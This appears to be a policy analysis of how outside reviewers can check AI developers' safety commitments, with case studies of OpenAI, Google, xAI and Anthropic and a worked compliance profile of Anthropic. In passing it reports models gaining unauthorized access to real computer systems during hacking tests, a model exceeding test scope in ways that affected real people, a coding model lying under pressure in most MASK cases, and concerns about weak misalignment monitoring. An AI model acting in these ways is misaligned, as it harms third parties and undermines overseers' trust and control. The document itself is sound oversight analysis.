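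A reviewer's ability to keep secrets matters because a review can itself create a security problem. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents arising through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what reviewers see, which makes it hard to tell when they are hiding something embarrassing. Developers can reduce the security risk by recording which files reviewers open, keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, and giving each reviewer access only to what they need.

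The timing of a review affects what it can show. A company that chooses when to commission reviews can wait until it expects to pass. Annual reviews prevent this, but staff may follow the rules more carefully in the weeks beforehand. If each review were tied to the release of a new model, staff would be most careful when it mattered most. But companies would resist a review that could delay a release, and problems would go undiscovered during long gaps between releases.

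After the review, the company can disclose nothing, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its plans for fixing any problems. Companies often announce that they have passed a security audit but show the report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. An announcement without findings gives the public very little information. For example, MORSECORP could truthfully have announced that an outside consultant had assessed its security, without mentioning the score.

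Managers and staff may be more open with a reviewer if the findings will stay inside the company. One compromise is for the reviewer to write a public summary while the board and the government receive the full report. Having the reviewer write the summary gives the company less opportunity to leave out bad news.

Homewood and colleagues also ask whether a company that fails a review should hold back its model. The company could proceed anyway, wait until it complies in a few key areas, or wait until it complies in all of them. They suggest that the company choose the key areas in advance, so that it can't decide after a bad result that the area was never important.

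They combine these choices into packages. In the cheapest one, a Big Four firm would read structural sources such as organization charts and board minutes at a time the company chose, and the company would announce that a review had taken place. They think leading developers could manage this. It might be a useful rehearsal, but an outsider could use it to fill in almost none of a Current Profile. In the middle package, a Big Four firm and an evaluation firm would also read internal documents and interview staff every year. The company would publish the overall result and share a summary privately with customers and government bodies.

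### Wrong results and silent staff

A reviewer may wrongly clear a company that has broken its own rules. Homewood and colleagues call this a false positive and think reviewers face strong incentives to produce one. A reviewer wants to keep a large client, especially when there are few others, and may be selling that client other services. However, a well-known reviewer also has a reason to avoid false positives, because they could damage its reputation.

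They recommend choosing a reviewer that does no other paid work for the company. But the evaluation firms that understand frontier models best often already work with the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

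A reviewer can also wrongly accuse a company that has kept its promises. Letting the company correct factual errors before publication would help, as long as it can't change the conclusions. For both kinds of error, Homewood and colleagues want reviewers to have enough information and to state clearly where they lacked it.

Employees may know the missing information but withhold it. They may fear retaliation, believe that speaking up will change nothing, or want to protect their pay. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards, and note that a successful model release could be such a reward. Confidentiality agreements may also seem to forbid an honest answer, and a record showing that the company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

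Their remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and bonuses for compliance. They also want managers to explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should tell a reviewer. When these measures work, they can be very useful, because employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management.

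A written whistleblowing policy may not be persuasive on its own. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Its experts also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not handled complaints in line with their policies.

What evidence a reviewer can get became a practical question when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on October 2, 2026, in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company replied with an internal memo and a public statement.

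OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly specify what they had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three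 fear that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted reviewer. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Someone at OpenAI who reads that a colleague lost his job over his communications with METR may well tell METR less in future, unless the company explains what employees were allowed to share. Constantin (2026) reported on October 31, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

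Clear written rules about what staff may share with a reviewer would help either side in such a dispute. The company could point to the rule an employee broke, or the employee could show that there wasn't one. Reviewers who interview a developer's staff should ask for those rules in advance, and record who chose the interviewees and whether a manager was in the room. If staff didn't feel free to mention problems, their silence is much weaker evidence that there were none.

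## Kinds of mismatch between commitment and practice

NIST calls any difference between the Current and Target Profiles a "gap". That term is enough for an organization planning its own improvements. An outside reviewer who used only that term would not distinguish a broken promise from an unfinished project or a missing document, although only the broken promise is clearly a reason to blame the developer.

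A reviewer of AI developers needs to separate at least five kinds of mismatch.

| Kind | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned work not yet done | The developer stated an aim, or made a promise that is not yet due | Record the goal and check progress later |
| Breach | A commitment applied, its wording is clear on the point, and evidence shows that the developer did not keep it | The developer corrects its practice and explains publicly what happened |
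| Disputed reading | The known facts break the rule on one plausible reading and not on another | Someone independent decides, and the developer rewrites the rule for future cases |
| Missing evidence | A record that outsiders lack would settle the question | Ask for that record and mark the entry "unknown" until it arrives |
| Rule changed before it applied | The developer weakened or withdrew the commitment before its condition was met | Keep both versions, ask for the reason, and review whether the new rule is adequate |

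Whether a missed date counts as a breach can depend on whether the developer promised to meet it or only planned to. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, points out that xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months. The update took six. That delay was not a breach, because xAI had only stated a plan. But xAI had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework by February 2025. If the draft doesn't count as a framework, the delay broke that promise.

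A developer accused of breaking a rule can nearly always find a reading of the rule under which it did nothing wrong. A reviewer should therefore treat the rule's meaning as disputed only if the text gives both sides some support, and should give more weight to an interpretation that the developer stated before needing it. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a reviewer could reasonably do the same, since developers can write their rules as clearly as they like.

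When a company changes a rule, the reviewer needs to know when the rule's condition was first met and when the change took effect. Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that can design a pandemic virus. If a model gains that ability on March 1, and the company keeps training it and deletes the promise on March 10, the company has broken its word. It would not have broken its word if it had deleted the promise on March 1 and the model had gained the ability on March 10, although the public would be no safer than in the first case.

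One episode can involve several kinds of mismatch, as shown by four cases compiled by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher's article for the group sorts the cases into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. It covers only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their commitments, but the cases are a useful test of the definitions.

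### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, lists several safeguards for that level, including a requirement for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment (wide use of the model inside the company). These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own initiative.

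OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, describes a system that monitors internal use of Codex but checks the model's actions only after they happen. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document that sets out how well its safeguards work and what risk remains.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI had already called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had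 this ability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, and added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding about autonomy.

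The framework's text offers some support to both sides. In the entry for High cybersecurity capability, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is necessary only where the risk it addresses could arise, because its procedure for choosing safeguards begins with the ways a risk could come about in a particular deployment.

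Two other passages favor the critics. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a misalignment Safeguards Report as its response to a model that has both that ability and a High capability in any category. If OpenAI had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for such models, it would hardly have needed a separate entry for cybersecurity. (OpenAI labels the responses in that table "potential", so it may have wanted a firmer rule for cybersecurity.) OpenAI also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims it might make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI would make this argument in a Safeguards Report, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report.

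An interpretation from before the dispute also helps, because it wasn't written to support either side. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 text, says the framework "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

The two readings differ mainly in the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI must install safeguards unless it shows that the model lacks long-range autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading, it needs them only if it finds that the model has that ability. The difference matters because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal.

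OpenAI handled a similar uncertainty about cybersecurity in the opposite way. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have installed the safeguards. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, had early access to the model and saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This is some evidence of endurance, but it does not prove that the model could carry out a whole attack without human direction.

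This mismatch is a dispute over how to read the framework. The text favors the critics' reading, but evidence about the model's autonomy is missing. If the critics are right and OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, OpenAI breached its commitment. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, which would help with later models but can't settle what the old wording required in February.

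Under OpenAI's framework, the company itself investigates possible violations and takes corrective action when it substantiates a report. California's attorney general could take a possible violation to court, but his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The suit the office filed against OpenAI in November concerns the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

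A second dispute about the same framework began after that attack. In July 2026, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

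The wording was clearer this time, and the dispute was over whether the model met the condition. An outsider would need OpenAI's own capability tests to settle it, so this is mainly a case of missing evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Pausing one run, even the largest, isn't obviously the same as halting development.

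### Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's rule in February 2026 came from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Under this rule, Google assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first deploys the model externally, and assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On February 12, Google released what it called "a major upgrade" to Deep Think, a specialized reasoning mode for difficult problems. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, but no safety results. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% on the same test.

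The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week after Deep Think.

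Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that the updated Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, some customers were using an unannounced model for a week, and Google's first answer was at best misleading. But Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson may have passed on a loose description of how the two models were related.

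Critics complained that a new model had appeared without a published evaluation. Their complaint involves three separate questions: whether the model was new, whether Google had to assess it again, and whether Google had to publish the assessment.

The answer to the first question does not settle the second, because Google's rule covers updated models as well as new ones. Mowshowitz reports that Google, after correcting its first statement, maintained that the improvement did not trigger the framework's requirements. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because Google lists reasoning among the abilities it measures when deciding whether performance has increased materially, and the update had more than doubled the score on a prominent reasoning test. In Google's favor, under the framework the steps of an assessment "do not need to be repeated" where an earlier one is still appropriate.

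Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on different grounds when people still thought Deep Think ran on the older model. Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that anyone willing to build the right software and pay for more computation could already get even stronger performance from existing models. On this view, developers should test each model with a large computing budget from the start, and a mode that only uses more computation should not need its own evaluation.

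Mowshowitz replied that if Google's software was no better than what others could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way when it was first released, and that if it was better, Deep Think needed its own tests. Making expensive computation easy to use also gives more people access to its results. Brown's point became less relevant to this case when the underlying model turned out to be new, but it applies to any developer that sells one model with several levels of effort.

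Google did not promise in its framework to publish risk assessments. It says only that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google had published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which gave outsiders reason to expect another, but that did not commit it to publishing another. SB 53 may have required more, because it makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model.

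Later that month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model's card, reported the results of a full evaluation under the framework that focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below Google's alert thresholds for biological and other unconventional weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. It reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. When Google accounted for the cost of the extra computation, the model did considerably worse at cyber tasks with Deep Think than without it.

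These results suggest that the release was not especially dangerous. They don't show whether Google knew this on February 12, because the card is dated only "February 2026" and doesn't include the dates of the tests. Google's failure to publish on release day did not breach the framework. It is disputed whether the framework required Google to assess the update again, and evidence is missing on whether Google finished the assessment before the release. A dated log of the tests would provide that evidence.

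### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's August 2025 framework made deploying a system conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK test. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK.

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure. The testers ask a question neutrally to learn what the model believes, then repeat the question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

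xAI counts an answer as dishonest if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Everything else counts as not dishonest, including refusals, evasive answers and questions on which the model has no consistent belief. The honesty rate is therefore not simply 100% minus the dishonesty rate. The LessWrong post on xAI's framework gives the figures for an earlier model, Grok 2, which lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14% and did something else in the remaining 23%.

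Secondary accounts sometimes confuse honesty and dishonesty rates. Gallagher writes that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. The threshold is a limit on dishonesty, so this makes sense only if 49% was the dishonesty rate. A model that was honest 49% of the time could have lied in up to 51% of cases, which would exceed the limit.

xAI labels the 71.9% figure for Grok Code Fast 1 as dishonesty, so there is no such confusion about it. xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's and suggested that this was partly because its safety training teaches the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent. It said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", since it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also said the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks that could help with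 weapons or cyberattacks.

According to Gallagher, xAI's position was that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but xAI did not mention the limit in the model card. As the LessWrong post notes, the limit has no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. xAI also acknowledged in the card that customers could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, which can act on a computer, than as a chatbot.

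This was a breach, and the clearest of the four cases. The rule was in force and set a numerical limit, which xAI's own measurement far exceeded. The breach did not violate SB 53, which took effect four months later. xAI could have held the model back, trained it to lie less, or announced an exception and defended it. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, saying that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". Still, outsiders could see the breach only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

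The breach is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, though. The LessWrong post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, since it measures whether a model will lie when asked to promote a particular conclusion. A model with dangerous goals could behave honestly throughout the test. A company could also meet the limit by training its model to dodge questions. xAI failed a compliance review on this point, but its rule would also fail an adequacy review, and a score of 45% would have given the public very little information about safety.

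Even a numerical rule can leave room for dispute. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that another xAI model has a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The model passes in one setting and fails in the other, and the sentence that sets xAI's limit doesn't specify which setting counts. xAI also issued new frameworks in December 2025 and June 2026, so a reviewer who judged the August 2025 release by either would be applying a document that did not exist at the time of the release.

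### Anthropic's pause commitment and its compliance document

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy contained the field's best-known promise, which Gallagher summarizes as "if a model hits capability X, implement safeguard Y, or pause". Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds.

Gallagher considers this the most important of the four cases because no existing law prevents it. Anthropic did not deny making the change. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His argument concerns whether the old rule was wise, and a reviewer can record it without deciding whether he was right.

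To find a breach, a reviewer would need evidence that before February 2026 a model had reached a threshold without the required safeguards, and that Anthropic had carried on anyway. Gallagher does not allege this, and on the available evidence Anthropic changed the rule before it applied. This classification is less certain than the one for xAI, because outsiders depend on Anthropic's own judgments about what its models could do. If a record showed that an earlier model had met the condition, the case would be a breach despite the later change of policy.

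Deleting a promise from one document doesn't cancel the same promise elsewhere. Anthropic had made a similar promise at the Seoul summit, so a reviewer should keep the Seoul promise in the target column after February 2026 and check whether Anthropic's newer policy still satisfies it.

A different problem is that Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote a thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had endorsed the law, and many readers might have expected it to submit the Responsible Scaling Policy as the required framework.

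None of the five kinds of mismatch fits this arrangement, because it is a difference between two targets. Anthropic may follow both documents perfectly. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Gallagher can't know the company's motive, but the point about the audit holds regardless. A reviewer should say which document the developer complied with, and anyone reviewing adequacy should examine whether the legal one requires much.

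Keeping separate documents can be reasonable. A company that can be fined for missing any commitment in its legal framework has a reason to leave out ambitious or experimental ones. If the law required a single document, the company might weaken its voluntary policy to match. OpenAI has made a similar choice. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, applies relevant parts of its approach to specific legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond them. With separate documents, however, the commitments outsiders care about most may be unenforceable.

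Putting the pause commitment in the legal document would not have preserved it either, because SB 53 lets a developer drop a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification. Johnston, who accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

### What a two-column comparison would catch

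Suppose a reviewer listed each developer's commitments in one column and its observed practice in the other, with no dates, versions or notes.

| Case | What the two columns would show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A gap on the critics' reading, and none on OpenAI's | That the result depends on the reading |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | An apparent gap on February 12, and none by the end of the month | Whether Google assessed the update before releasing it |
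| Grok Code Fast 1 | A limit of 50% and a score of 71.9% | How little the test reveals about catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | No gap against the current policy | That the previous policy contained the commitment |

The comparison works well only in the xAI case, because xAI published both the limit and the score, and the two use the same scale. It would work equally well for other exact commitments, such as a promise to publish a report by a certain date, but many promises in safety frameworks are less exact.

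For GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would settle the dispute, without noticing, by choosing which words to copy into the target column. A reviewer who wrote "misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability" would find that OpenAI had failed, but adding "if the model has long-range autonomy" would probably change the finding to compliance. Copying the developer's exact wording, with the surrounding passages, would at least let readers see that there was a choice.

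The result for Deep Think would depend on when the reviewer looked. On February 12, the reviewer might have accused Google of skipping an evaluation that it may already have finished. By March, the reviewer could have filled the cell from the model card, and might have assumed that Google did the evaluation before the release. Recording the dates of release, testing and publication separately would prevent both mistakes, though the testing date would still be blank.

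The method handles Anthropic's change worst. Anyone who looked only at the current policy would find no missing safeguard and no overdue pause, so Anthropic would look better than xAI, which left its rule in place and broke it. That ranking may be fair as a judgment about keeping promises, but it could easily be wrong about how much protection the public has lost, because xAI exceeded a limit on a test of doubtful value, whereas Anthropic gave up a commitment to stop.

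## A worked profile of one developer

A comparison of Current and Target Profiles would miss much less if it also recorded versions, dates, sources and verifiers. Anthropic is a good developer to try this on because it publishes both its safety goals and long reports on the current state of its models, and METR has done external reviews of some of those reports.

### Three ways to make a framework checkable

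A reviewer first has to turn a policy's wording into something they can check. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this: grade the text as it stands, break it into controls, or rate the maturity of the company's processes.

Anthropic's promise about the security of its model weights can illustrate all three. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on who can bypass those filters, and "a number of noteworthy security controls".

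The reviewer can grade the text as it stands by checking whether Anthropic has kept up these protections. The grade can be pass or fail, or a degree of compliance. This takes little work, and readers can match each grade to a sentence in the policy. But two reviewers could easily disagree about which security controls are noteworthy, and a failing grade would give the company little idea of what to fix.

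Using controls means replacing the promise with a list of specific measures, such as those that stop a single employee from copying the weights. Anthropic (2026) provides material for such a list on the policy's update page, in an October 2024 description of the security it was planning. Nobody would have standing access to the weights. An employee who needed them would have to use a hardware security device, give a reason and get approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders.

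A reviewer with access to the company's systems could answer yes or no for each of these. But writing a full set of controls takes a lot of work, and rigid controls can make it harder for a company to respond to new risks. Anthropic also called the 2024 descriptions non-binding, so a missing control would not in itself be a breach.

A maturity rating covers a whole process. For access to the weights, level 1 might mean that managers grant it case by case, and level 3 that everyone follows one documented procedure and the company measures how well it works. At level 5, an independent party would have verified that the process was among the best anywhere. Such ratings cost a lot to set up and can lead a company to keep refining a process when a single repair would do. For example, a company at any maturity level should disconnect a server that is exposed to the internet.

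Someone outside Anthropic can't test its controls or watch its processes, so for most commitments they can only grade the text. Homewood and colleagues accept that a reviewer may have to report being unable to determine compliance, and an outsider will often have to do so.

### Which part of Anthropic's policy is the target?

Version 3.4 of the policy has been in force since July 8, 2026. Its main table lists four thresholds of capability or use in the left column, Anthropic's own plans for each in the middle, and Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry on the right.

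The middle and right columns can differ widely. One threshold is for AI that can replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organization. Its own plan for the same threshold includes ambitious security research projects and a system for logging and analyzing all its critical AI development work, but not a promise to reach RAND's fourth level.

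Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the recommendations in the right-hand column because its competitors might go ahead regardless. It dropped its commitment to pause for much the same reason. In an appendix, it does commit to staying in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The middle column belongs in the Target Profile because it contains what Anthropic has said it will do. The right-hand column is more useful as the standard in an adequacy review. Anthropic wrote that standard, so it would have little basis for objecting to it.

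The difference between the columns matters now because Anthropic has said that it has reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company said it based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, since the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase.

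One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it was uncertain but didn't think the model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research. A reviewer who profiled each model but not the company would have missed the determination.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a separate list of goals with target dates. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments" but public goals it will grade itself against, so missing one would not break a promise. When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, with the date it set the goal. This gives reviewers the dated copies that NIST's method lacks.

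### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing it has to a Current Profile. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), they are scheduled for every three to six months. The latest, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily.

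Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that severe misalignment which shows up everywhere but has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. Anthropic is less sure of its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

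Anthropic called this risk "very low" in February and raised its estimate to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Those incidents also show that an honest account of current practice can be incomplete. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems on three occasions during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

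Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to correct the count before METR had examined anything.

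Another case arose outside Anthropic, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

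### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

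Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

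This agreement means less over time because limited capability is a temporary protection. Under Anthropic's own recommendations, a developer can rely heavily on this protection at first, when the risk is only plausible, but needs stronger evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's judgment applied to July's models, and Anthropic had released another by November.

The point about monitoring should also worry anyone writing a profile from public documents. METR thought the redacted public version gave readers too favorable a picture, which they would have had no way to correct. Redactions usually leave gaps that a careful reader can mark as unknown.

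### Six commitments

A profile of Anthropic could have dozens of rows. These six cover its reports, its safeguards, its goals and its internal procedures.

| Commitment, with version and date | Observed practice | Source | Who verified it | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months (policy version 3.0, February 24, 2026, and later versions) | Reports in February and on August 14, 2026 | SiliconANGLE; Anthropic | Anyone can check the dates | None |
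| Commission an outside review if a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) | METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment | Jurkovic and colleagues | METR, which published the review | None found; whether Anthropic had to commission a review cannot be determined |
| Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, including security for model weights (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) | Anthropic describes its weight security in the August report | Anthropic | No outsider, for these specific protections | Cannot be determined |
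| Find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as its bug bounty participants do, by January 1, 2027 (roadmap, February 19, 2026) | Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic only | None, by Anthropic's account |
| Publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could be significantly riskier than those already analyzed (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) | Anthropic describes a review before internal deployment, and covered Model 2 in the August report | Anthropic; SiliconANGLE | Nobody outside, because the date of any determination is not public | Cannot be determined |
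| Let staff report breaches of the policy without retaliation (noncompliance policy, posted March 24, 2026) | The procedure exists; how staff use it is not public | Anthropic | Anyone can read the procedure; no outsider has confirmed that it works | None in the text; whether it works cannot be determined |

The schedule for Risk Reports is the easiest row to check. Anthropic published the August report ten days before the six-month limit, counting from February 24, when version 3.0 took effect. A reviewer should still record both the publication date and the date the report covers, because the report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15, a month before it came out. A company that switched between these dates from one cycle to the next could gain a month without appearing late. Anthropic lists the coverage dates of Risk Reports among its policy changes since February.

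It is unclear whether Anthropic was obliged to get an outside review. In August it said that it had not reached the threshold for automated AI research. If that is right, the first condition did not apply, and METR's review was voluntary unless the Trust had asked for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the obligation may already have applied in August. Because METR reviewed the report anyway, the answer does not change this row, but it would matter a great deal if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers.

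Anthropic has since gone further than this row requires. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. A reviewer could add that commitment as a separate row, but it should not change the grade for the older one.

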